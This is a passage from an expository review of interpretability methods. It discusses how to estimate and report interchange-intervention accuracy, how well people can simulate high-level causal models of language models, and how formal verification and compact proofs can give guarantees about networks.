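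Researchers can also test more often where they expect failures. If a suspicious kind of swap makes up 1% of the target distribution but 50% of the tests, counting each such result as one fiftieth of a test keeps the average correct. Asiaee proves that confidence sequences still work with these weights, even when the researcher changes the sampling in response to earlier failures. Sampling guided by earlier failures brought no clear gain in the experiments. It took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor reduced network scored below 70%, while ordinary random sampling took 88. But that network failed on almost half its tests, so random sampling found failures easily. Guided sampling should help more when failures are rare and researchers have a good idea of where to look.

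It is sometimes possible to bound IIA without counting failures. A small change in a network's output scores cannot change its answer if the top answer is far ahead. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, shows that if the top answer always leads by at least $\gamma$ after an intervention, and the average squared difference between the two models' output scores is $D$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} \geq 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}.$$

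With a lead of 5 and an average squared difference of 0.05, the IIA is at least 99.2%. The bound suits reduced networks, which output a score for every answer. It is less useful for high-level models that a person could simulate, because they usually output only the answer.

### What a score of 78% can conceal

Intermediate scores are the hardest to interpret. An IIA of 78% might mean that the high-level model fails at random on about a fifth of swaps, or that it works for one kind of input and fails for another. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these cases apart.

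They trained GPT-2 small to work out whether "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" is true, where each of the three parts is true about half the time. Then they tested a deliberately crude high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. At one location partway through the network, distributed alignment search (DAS) found an alignment with an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 78%. Always predicting "true" would be right 62.5% of the time, so the alignment did better than a constant guess.

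To see what, they tried swaps between many pairs of inputs in both directions. They linked two inputs if both swaps gave the predicted answer, then looked for large groups with at least 98% of the possible links. The inputs split by whether "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true. When it is false, the final answer equals $o_3$, so a place that stores only $o_3$ appears to store the answer. When it is true, the final answer is true whatever $o_3$ is, so swapping $o_3$ has no effect.

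This account comes close to predicting the score. If the place stores only $o_3$, the swaps should turn out as follows:

| "$o_1$ and $o_2$" in the base | "$o_1$ and $o_2$" in the source | Share of pairs | Swaps that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | 100% |
| false | true | 3/16 | 50% |
| true | false | 3/16 | 50% |
| true | true | 1/16 | 100% |

The total is 13/16, or about 81%. The successes in the last row are not evidence for the high-level model, because every answer there is "true" no matter what the swap does.

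The pattern of failures also shows how to improve the high-level model, by adding "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a variable. When Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on that variable, they found $o_1$ as a separate part of it. They concluded that the network computes "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$" rather than the logically equivalent "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)".

They also studied Gemma-2 2B on a task where it reads ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then names who filled a particular container. The high-level model finds the position of the right sentence and outputs the name in it. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were linked, but the high-level model worked well when the right sentence was one of the first three or the last. A rule based on position alone selected inputs on which the IIA was 90%, and a classifier that used features from inside the network raised this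 to 98%. The simpler rule may still be more useful to someone simulating the network, because they can apply it themselves and know when not to trust their prediction.

High scores within a group need a baseline as well. In Llama-3.1 8B, Li and colleagues tested a subspace that was supposed to represent the language people speak in a city. Its IIA was only 14.3%, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would pass. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a failure of the subspace.

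Selecting inputs on which a high-level model works will raise its score, even when the failures are random. Li and colleagues guard against this by training classifiers to assign new inputs to the groups. Researchers should also report the share of inputs that a selected group covers along with its score. Otherwise they could make any high-level model look faithful by testing it on fewer and fewer inputs.

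### Errors across ten variables

Most published scores concern one or two variables, while a useful high-level model of a complicated task might need many more. Suppose it has ten, and each has an IIA of 95% when researchers test it separately. A person who relies on all ten wants to know how often every one of them matches the network. If failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one variable makes a failure of another neither more nor less likely, the answer is

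$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

To reach 90% for all ten, each variable would need a score of about 99%.

The combined figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. It stays at 95% if all ten variables fail on the same tests, but drops to 50% if no two fail on the same test.

| Score of each variable | All fail on the same tests | Independent failures | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
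| 95% | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 99% |

The groups that Li and colleagues found are a reason to doubt independence, since failures there clustered on particular kinds of input. If the same inputs are difficult for every variable, the combined figure will be closer to the first column. But changing several variables at once can cause failures that no separate test reveals, and none of the columns accounts for these. An incorrect intermediate value also doesn't always change the final answer, so the person's predictions of the output could be more accurate than the figures in the table. Only testing the variables together can establish the combined accuracy. Li and colleagues worked mainly with single variables, and they expect accumulated errors to make large, well-explained groups harder to find in more complex models.

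### Working out a required score

The score required for a particular use depends on how often the person can tolerate being wrong. Someone who can accept one wrong prediction in a thousand needs a score of at least 99.9%. The lower end of the confidence interval has to reach that level, not just the measured score. This takes about 3,000 tests if none fail, or about 4,700 if one fails.

When the tolerable rate isn't obvious, costs can supply it. Suppose that relying on a wrong prediction costs $L$, and that a person can avoid the risk by checking the prediction some other way at a cost of $c$. Relying on the high-level model is cheaper on average when $(1-F)L < c$, so the required score is

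$$F > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

If an expert can check a prediction for $2 and a mistake costs $40, the threshold is 95%. If a mistake costs $20,000, the threshold is 99.99%, and showing that the high-level model meets it takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. The same model could easily be good enough for the first use and far too unreliable for the second.

The easiest check is often to run the network and read its output. This makes $c$ very small and the required score very high, so a high-level model is rarely worth using just to predict the network's output. It is more useful for questions that one run can't answer, such as which internal fact led to a decision.

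The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If wrongly predicting that a network will refuse a dangerous request does much more harm than the opposite mistake, researchers should measure the two failure rates separately and weight each by the harm that mistake causes. The failure rate must also be measured on the questions the person will ask, so for predicting ordinary outputs, $F$ should be the accuracy on ordinary runs instead of the IIA.

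### What to report beside the score

More tests give a better estimate of the score, but they can't show that the score measures the right thing. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimation and identification. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a measurement supports a causal claim. For DAS, one such assumption is that the search found a variable the network uses, rather than an artefact of training the alignment.

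Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state these assumptions openly, as economists do when they claim that a policy caused an outcome. They ask researchers to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how far the conclusion depends on it, or state what finding would count against it.
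5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, though six papers discussed some in passing. They also report finding no such section in a set of 30 papers. This second result is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, which would rarely reveal a section of the main text. Neither set was a random sample. The recommendation doesn't depend on these counts, since a reader can't judge a causal claim without knowing the assumptions behind it.

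For Alpaca's high-level model with two boundaries, a full report would put the following beside its score of 86%:

| What to report | Alpaca's price task |
|---|---|
| Inputs and swaps behind the average | Amounts and price ranges, leaving out very narrow and very wide ranges |
| Freedom of the search | A learned rotation with 16.8 million entries, and the number of layers and tokens searched |
| Baselines | 50% for a random rotation, up to 69% for a random network, 72% for the best rival with different variables |
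| Number of independent tests, with an interval | With 1,000 tests fixed in advance, for example, 82% to 90% |
| Location of the failures | The kinds of amounts and ranges behind the 14% of swaps that failed |
| Accuracy on ordinary runs | About 85% |
| Main identification assumption, with evidence | That Alpaca uses the variables DAS found, supported by alignments that still worked after changes to the prompt |

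## Does simulating the high-level model count as simulating the network?

Lipton's test covers every calculation in the network, so on a strict reading, a person who works through a high-level model doesn't meet it, even if the model has an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on a large and varied set of swaps. In Alpaca's price task, the person makes two comparisons and combines the results, while the network performs about 14 billion operations for every token.

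There is a good case for a looser reading, though. People can describe the same computation at several levels of detail, and someone who follows it correctly at one level has arguably followed the computation.

### Following the algorithm but not the arithmetic

The vision scientist David Marr set out the best-known account of these levels in 1982. The computational level covers what a system does and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system does it, including what information it represents and what steps it takes. The implementation level covers where in the machine or brain each step happens. Alpaca's high-level model belongs to the algorithmic level.

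Two people who add 36 and 59, one on paper and one on an abacus, can both carry the one. Their hands move differently, but someone who watches the abacus and writes down the matching digits has followed the addition.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik uses Marr's levels to argue that different people need different explanations of the same AI system. If a bank uses a program to assess loans, a teller needs to know how to enter a date of birth, and a rejected applicant needs to know which facts counted against them. Neither needs to know the program's parameters. Zednik holds that knowing the parameters isn't necessary for understanding a system and usually isn't sufficient, since engineers who already have all of them are often the first to ask for a better explanation.

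Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things a person might know about a program. The last column applies them to Alpaca.

| Kind of transparency | What the person knows | What would supply it for the price task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | The high-level model |
| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | The alignment map, plus an account of how the layers compute each variable |
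| Run | What happened in one run, on particular hardware and data | A record of the calculations for one question |

Creel argues that a person can have one kind of transparency without the others. Working through the high-level model gives functional transparency for one task. Stepping through the whole network gives something closer to run transparency, and a person could finish without knowing which algorithm they had carried out, as Beisbart's super-scientist Susan might. So Lipton's test is harder than the relaxed one, but it also provides a different kind of knowledge, which has its own uses. For example, a record of a run might reveal that a faulty chip had corrupted one of Alpaca's answers, which the high-level model would not show.

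Functional transparency can also be an illusion. Creel's example is climate models, which accumulate "kludges", local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical justification. These fixes can alter the algorithm and make a tidy description of it false. Training could leave a network with similar exceptions to its high-level model.

Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm when the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, after a suitable change of coordinates. By this definition, a person who works through such an algorithm is carrying out the same algorithm as the network.

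They also consider a network that almost implements an algorithm. Suppose it compares pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats one pair of different objects as a match. A high-level model that includes this exception would be exact, but the simpler model without it might explain more, because it lets us say that the network mistook the pair for a match. In the exact model, that answer is part of the algorithm rather than a mistake. But a person who wants to predict the network's outputs needs to include the exception.

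*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) uses a version of causal abstraction to define when a language model simulates another system, such as a fair coin toss. Under a definition like this, Alpaca simulates its high-level model, and so does a person who works through that model on paper. It doesn't follow that the person simulates Alpaca, because nothing in their calculation corresponds to most of Alpaca's activations.

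A person who works through an exact high-level model therefore seems to be simulating the network's *algorithm* for one task. Calling this "simulating the network" would wrongly suggest that they could predict its behaviour on other tasks or find a fault in a single run.

### Would a faithful explanation make the network unnecessary?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to using one model to explain another. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it.

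"Completely faithful" implies "equal" only if faithful means the same in every respect. An exact causal abstraction has to match the network only on the chosen variables and interventions, and can leave out everything else. Similarly, cellular automaton rule 128 predicts exactly which blocks of cells will be all 1s under rule 146, but its output isn't enough to recover the individual cells.

Rudin mainly criticizes explanations that researchers fit to a model's outputs. One example involves COMPAS, a commercial system that scores how likely defendants in the US are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only those two. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries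 of predictions" instead of explanations. This is a good criticism of explanations tested only on outputs, but it applies less to high-level models that have passed interchange tests.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to a broader form of the objection. Critics say that a simple explanatory model can't provide much understanding because it computes a different function from the original model and sometimes gives different outputs. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientists regularly learn from models that are false in known ways.

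The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two pressures differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does. People still use the simpler law because it is easier to calculate with and picks out the main causal pattern.

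Fleisher says such idealisations are useful because they make a model simple enough to understand, mark some details as making no difference, and direct attention to one causal pattern among many. For example, a model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bats don't meet either assumption, but the assumptions help isolate how sharing can benefit the bats that do it.

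This reply rebuts the claim that an imperfect model can't explain anything, but it helps less when someone has to rely on a particular prediction. Fleisher notes that scientists understand well the conditions under which the gas law works, but an average IIA can't be used to work out when a high-level model works. The groups of inputs that Li and colleagues looked for come closer to showing this. The reply also defends the claim that a high-level model can provide understanding, not the claim that running it simulates the network, since applying the gas law doesn't amount to following each molecule.

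### When to use the high-level model instead

Fleisher concedes Rudin's point that nobody would need a complicated model if a simple one reproduced its performance perfectly. Rudin thinks this happens often. A model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always trying to build an interpretable model as accurate as the black box for high-stakes decisions.

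Both of Rudin's cases involve structured data, such as a table with meaningful columns. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, and it surely has them in open-ended language tasks too.

Whether to replace a network with a high-level model should depend on how well the model does the task, not on how well it matches the network. Alpaca's high-level model is always right about prices, while Alpaca is right about 85% of the time. Anyone who only wants to check prices should use the model's two comparisons, whether or not Alpaca makes them too. But the high-level model takes three numbers as input, while Alpaca takes a question in English. A practical replacement might use a network to extract the numbers and a fixed rule to compare them.

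Other high-level models can't replace the networks they describe. The one for school science questions has to be given the right answer, so it would be useless to a student. A high-level model is worth keeping as an explanation when the network also does things that the model leaves out, or when someone else has already deployed the network and an inspector has to assess it.

### The human error budget

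A person who uses a high-level model to predict a network's output can go wrong in two ways. They can make a mistake in working through the model, or they can work through it correctly and get an answer that the network doesn't give. If $h$ is the share of questions on which the person makes a mistake, and $m$ is the share on which the high-level model and the network disagree, then

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} \leq h + m.$$

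For ordinary questions about prices, $m$ is about 15%. If the person makes a mistake on 5% of questions, at most 20% of their predictions will be wrong. The actual figure will probably be a little lower because the answers are yes or no, so the two errors cancel when they happen together. If they are independent, the share of wrong predictions is

$$0.05\times0.85 + 0.95\times0.15 = 18.5\%.$$

A person who simulated the high-level model without mistakes would still mispredict the network's output 15% of the time, so better training could remove only 3.5 percentage points of error. For predicting the results of swaps instead of ordinary outputs, $m$ is 100% minus the IIA, or 14%.

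The more steps a high-level model has, the more of the error comes from the person simulating it. Rudin points out that if people entering data for COMPAS mistype 1% of its 130 or more items, most forms will contain an error. For 130 items, the share of forms with an error is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. A high-level model with that many steps would be hard to use even if it matched the network perfectly.

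A more faithful model can therefore lead to worse predictions. Suppose researchers have a short high-level model and a more detailed one for the same task. The table assumes that human errors are independent, that any error makes the answer wrong, and that human errors never cancel out mismatches between the model and the network.

| | Short model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 3 | 12 |
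| Mismatch with the network | 12% | 5% |
| Wrong predictions with one slip per 100 steps | 14.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong predictions with one slip per 500 steps | 12.5% | 7.3% |

The detailed model is better only for the more careful person. Researchers who choose a high-level model by its IIA alone won't notice this.

### How well do people simulate small models?

Several experiments measure the human part of the error, but none used a high-level model of a language model. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote sets of rules describing what imaginary aliens like to eat or which medicines they need. The rules didn't come from a network, so every mistake was a human one. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, excluding the others mainly because they failed practice questions. Participants had to choose something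 the rules would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether a recommendation's correctness would change if one fact changed.

Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took, and each extra concept, defined once and then used in other rules, added about six. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept in full, although Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to help. They suggest that the named concepts may have made the rules harder to scan. This is a problem for the relaxed standard, since high-level models consist largely of named intermediate variables.

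Larger rule sets had no clear effect on accuracy, probably because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. At six seconds per concept, people would need only about a minute longer for a model with ten variables than for one with none, although the experiment tested no more than five. Accuracy varied more with the type of question, and was lower when people had to say whether a change would matter, even though a guess would be right half the time.

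*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) found a similar difference with a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants took about 50 seconds to simulate one recommendation and about 112 seconds to answer a question about a change, which required several simulations in a row and which they found harder. Predicting an interchange intervention also takes more than one step, since the person has to work out a variable's value on the source input and then finish the calculation on the base input, so an error budget for these interventions should allow for the extra steps.

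In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants predicted apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. The model they saw had either two or eight inputs, and they were shown either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone received the same predictions, so only the presentation could affect the results.

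In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same results.

Being able to simulate the model didn't help people notice its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The difference almost disappeared when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added a note saying that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. Someone who simulates a high-level model may similarly predict its output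 correctly without noticing that the output is wrong.

Other experiments give a rough idea of how large the human error can be. In *Interpretable Models for Understanding Immersive Simulations* (2019), people got 83% right on a forward-simulation test with the best model. If someone made mistakes at that rate with Alpaca's high-level model, and their mistakes were independent of the mismatch between that model and Alpaca, they would predict only about 73% of Alpaca's answers. People made many more mistakes when Slack and colleagues had them trace small models by hand.

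Hase and Bansal tested explanations that don't match the network exactly, so their results reflect both human error and that mismatch. They collected more than 2,100 answers from 32 students. Only two of twenty comparisons showed a clear improvement, and about one would be expected by chance even if no explanation helped. In one, showing students a similar known example to explain a prediction raised their accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 percentage points. The other was a gain from LIME on income records. Students' ratings of an explanation also didn't predict how much it helped them with edited inputs, so feeling that one understands a network is poor evidence of being able to simulate it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes similarly mixed results from other studies.

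### An experiment with a tested high-level model

No study seems to have taken a high-level model that researchers had tested by intervening on a language model and asked people to simulate it. A narrow search of papers since June 2025 found none, though an older or less obvious one may exist. The experiment wouldn't be hard to run, and Alpaca's price task would be a good place to start.

Researchers could randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would see only examples of Alpaca's answers. The second would also get the model with two boundaries, which had an IIA of 86%. The third would get the other model, which finds the midpoint of the range and checks how far the price is from it, and which had an IIA of 70%. Both high-level models give the right answer to every ordinary question.

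Ordinary questions would therefore be a poor test. Even if half the outputs were right and half wrong, as in Hase and Bansal's setup, both high-level models would score exactly 50%, as would anyone who just answered the questions correctly.

Swaps would be much more informative. Suppose the base question has a range of $2.00 to $6.00 and a price of $7.50, and the source question has a range of $1.00 to $5.00 and a price of $3.00. Researchers copy one part of the network's state from the source to the base and ask participants what Alpaca will say.

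- One group believes that this part stores whether the price is at or below the upper bound. That is true in the source, and $7.50 is above the lower bound of $2.00, so they should predict "Yes".
- The other group believes that it stores the midpoint of the range. The midpoint becomes $3.00, and $7.50 is more than $2.00 away from it, so they should predict "No".

Researchers would then compare the participants' answers with their high-level model's to get $h$, the high-level model's answers with Alpaca's to get $m$, and the participants' answers with Alpaca's to get the total error. With an IIA of 86% and independent human mistakes on 5% of questions, people using the model with two boundaries should get about 82% of a random sample of swaps right. A much lower score would mean that people can't use the model as easily as its size suggests.

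### Language models in place of people

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models as the participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests explanations of programs that classify text, such as one that decides whether a film review is positive. A language model, the simulator, reads a description of the task and examples of the classifier's decisions with explanations. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts without any explanation. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of this test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. The explanation methods ranked in much the same order with different simulators. Poché and colleagues present the approach as an approximation that can help people decide which human studies are worth running.

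In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reported that simulators can score well without relying on the explanations. The classifier was wrong on half of the test items, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would score 50%. Yet simulators given only a task description and the class names scored above 70% on several datasets. To do this, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors (50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70%). Presumably the same texts were hard for both the simulators and the classifier.

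Explanations added little to these scores, whatever their quality. In one test, the classifier had to use biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method associated dentists with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another listed words such as "professor" and "scholarship" as evidence that a biography was not a dentist's. The simulator's average score was 71.2% with either method.

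Researchers can try to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", but that creates another shortcut. The best-scoring explanation under these conditions only revealed which name belonged to which label. It didn't describe how the classifier works, but it would let a simulator go back to doing the task itself.

These results don't prove that simulators make no use of explanations. Explanations helped most on hard distinctions, such as between anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't easily find the answer without them. Three of the four simulators benefited slightly from explanations, while Llama-3.1 8B did not. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends testing more of the classifier's errors, using several simulators, and adding a baseline explanation that only leaks the labels.

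If the high-level model has explicit rules, an ordinary program can run them without mistakes and compare the results with the network's, so researchers don't need a language model to measure the mismatch. They then only have to measure the human error rate. Language models could help find confusing instructions before a study begins, but they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as people.

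## Does agreement on tested inputs extend to untested ones?

High-level models are useful partly for predicting what a network will do on untested inputs. But interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over tested inputs, so it only supports conclusions about inputs drawn from the same distribution. Suppose a high-level model agrees with a network on 99% of test questions, and all the disagreements involve one kind of question that makes up 1% of the test. If users ask that kind of question 40% of the time, agreement falls to 60%.

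If the test leaves out a kind of question altogether, the average agreement contains no information about it. More tests from the same source will eventually find rare errors, but they won't fill this gap. An attacker who benefits from a mismatch can also search deliberately for the one input in a billion on which the high-level model is wrong.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of correctly nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. They tested how well the models predicted closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

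They then simplified the second layer's attention head, which looks for the most recent bracket that is still open. The head compares lists of numbers, and they kept only the few directions in which those lists varied most over 1,000 training strings. With four directions, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the network on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the simplified version often disagreed with the network, which was still almost always right.

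Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating the network's accuracy. It made the head put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading it over several. The simplified version matched the network on every test set except the one with deeper nesting than in training. On that set, the network was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version did slightly better.

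Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified numbers capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions that the network needs for unfamiliar strings. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but a feature that matters for unusual inputs can be faint even in data that includes it.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer networks trained on Java functions to complete computer code. When the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier in the function, simplifying one attention head cut agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. More deeply nested Java showed no clear gap, so new data doesn't always expose a bad simplification.

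These networks were small, and the simplified versions weren't high-level causal models that had passed interchange tests. Models that have passed those tests might hold up better on untested inputs. For example, the alignments found in Alpaca still worked after changes to the prompt. But that evidence also comes from a sample of inputs, and a different change might have broken the alignments.

Inputs very close to tested ones can also cause problems. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins, which describe a network's activations as a short list of labelled features. They replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. Across five families of language models, the overlap in the worst-affected layer was equivalent to keeping between about 8 and 16 of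 the 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap in the worst case was equivalent to keeping about two. Some of this instability comes from the networks themselves. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token for 21% of the single-synonym replacements, so a change in the features doesn't always mean the description is wrong.

### Abstraction in formal verification

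Engineers who prove that software is safe use the word "abstraction" differently. For them, a simplified system is a *sound* abstraction if it can do everything the original can, and possibly more. So if the simplified system can't do anything dangerous, neither can the original. False alarms are still possible, because the simplified system may be able to do something dangerous that the original can't.

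Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, give an example with two neurons. An imaginary drone steers away from an intruder using the intruder's distance $x$, between 4 and 6, and its angle of approach $y$, between 1 and 5:

$$h_1 = 2x + 3y, \qquad h_2 = x + y, \qquad o = h_1 - h_2.$$

The steering angle $o$ must never exceed 20. We can't test infinitely many inputs, but we can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. The first neuron's value lies between 11 and 27, and the second's between 5 and 11. The abstraction keeps only these two ranges, so it loses the information that both neurons depend on the same inputs. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower bound of 11 − 11 = 0 on the output and an upper bound of 27 − 5 = 22.

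This range certainly contains every output of the network, but it goes above 20, so the proof fails. The alarm is false. The first neuron reaches 27 only when $y$ is 5, and the second falls to 5 only when $y$ is 1. Verification researchers call an impossible case like this a spurious counterexample, and they respond by refining the abstraction, which means making it more detailed. Here it is enough to split the range of $y$ in half:

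| Range of $y$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 11 to 21 | 5 to 9 | 2 to 16 |
| 3 to 5 | 17 to 27 | 7 to 11 | 6 to 20 |

The output never exceeds 20 in either half, so the property holds for every input. Splitting $x$ instead would have left an upper bound of 21 and required more work. Algebra gives $o = x + 2y$, whose exact range is 6 to 16. Wang and colleagues wrote a program that keeps formulas like this where it can and uses plain ranges where a nonlinear function prevents this.

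A sound abstraction can also be a smaller network. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. Any upper limit on the smaller network's output therefore also holds for the original. To make merging safe, they first split each neuron into up to four, grouped by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether raising their value raises or lowers the output. They then merge only neurons from the same group.

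When the verifier finds an input on which the small network breaks the limit, the method runs that input through the original. If the original breaks the limit too, the fault is real. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons again and repeats the proof. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden neurons each, this was faster in most cases than verifying the original directly. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) builds on newer software that uses the same cycle of abstraction and refinement.

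A high-level model checked only by sampling is not sound in this sense, because interchange tests don't establish that every disagreement falls on the safe side. For example, anyone can prove in one line that Alpaca's high-level model never answers "Yes" when a price is above the upper bound. But the proof guarantees nothing about Alpaca itself, because the high-level model doesn't represent Alpaca's mistakes.

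Instead of sampling, one could prove that the two models' outputs never differ by more than some amount $\delta$. Any property that the high-level model satisfies by a margin larger than $\delta$ would then hold for the network too. The high-level model would be sound, but possibly much less informative. Knowing that a steering angle is between 0 and 22 may help rule out an accident, but it hardly helps a person predict which way the drone will turn.

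### Guarantees around a single input

Software that verifies neural networks can also verify explanations of them, at least over a small region around one input. When Hadad and colleagues did this for small vision networks, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed faithful everywhere in the region, depending on the dataset. The circuits proved faithful were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for sampling.

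Ladner and Althoff calculated a bound $\delta$ on the difference between single layers of GPT-2 and their stand-ins, over regions meant to cover the synonyms of each word in a sentence. In an early layer, the stand-in typically reproduced every activation to within 1, but altering the sentence also produced changes of that size in the network itself. The bound was larger in later layers, where attacks also revealed larger actual errors, so the increase wasn't due only to looseness in the bound.

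Training the stand-in to keep its proven error bound small reduced that bound by about 90% at layer 6, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every change in the region. The verifier also can't yet propagate a region through the whole network. Ladner and Althoff instead built a separate region for each layer from observed activations, so their bounds don't combine into a guarantee for the full path from sentence to output.

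Some guarantees cover regions too small to contain any other text. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined two attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had identified as detecting a repeated word. They allowed every number representing the sentence to change by up to 0.0005 and asked whether the head would still attend most to the same token. They could guarantee this for all 60 test sentences with one head but for only one sentence with the other, though the second head had shown the expected pattern in only 36 of the unaltered sentences. By their calibration, even a change of 0.001 is only about 3% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the region contains no sentence except the original.

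They also tested their method on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. They certified 41.1% of cases as stable, and a search for counterexamples showed that at most 90.9% could be. Each case took about 45 minutes. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates one error term by sampling and adds a safety factor, so those results are not fully proven.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

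A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to cover all its possible inputs without trying them one by one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. This task has $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 of these networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

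The networks find the maximum with an attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The head then copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

A proof based on this explanation has two parts. One is a mathematical argument that a certain program never overstates the accuracy of any network with this design. The other is a record of running that program on the trained network. The program uses the explanation to skip calculations, and uses the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. A wrong explanation therefore makes the proven accuracy too low.

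One of these programs checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. To cover the input 3, 7, 50, 12, for example, it checks inputs such as 3, 3, 50, 12 and 7, 7, 50, 12. The attention head outputs a weighted average, so a mix of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. If the network gets all the related simple inputs right, it must also get the original right.

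Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally established less:

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one method for tightening the error bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |
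| Use a cruder approximation of one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Proving the 95.31% bound takes about four million times less computation than trying every input. The bounds also measure the quality of the explanation. Among proofs of the same type, networks that fitted the explanation more closely tended to get higher bounds.

A lower bound on accuracy does not guarantee that a safety property holds for every input. With a bound of 95.31%, the proof does not cover roughly 787,000 inputs, and an attacker could choose one of them.

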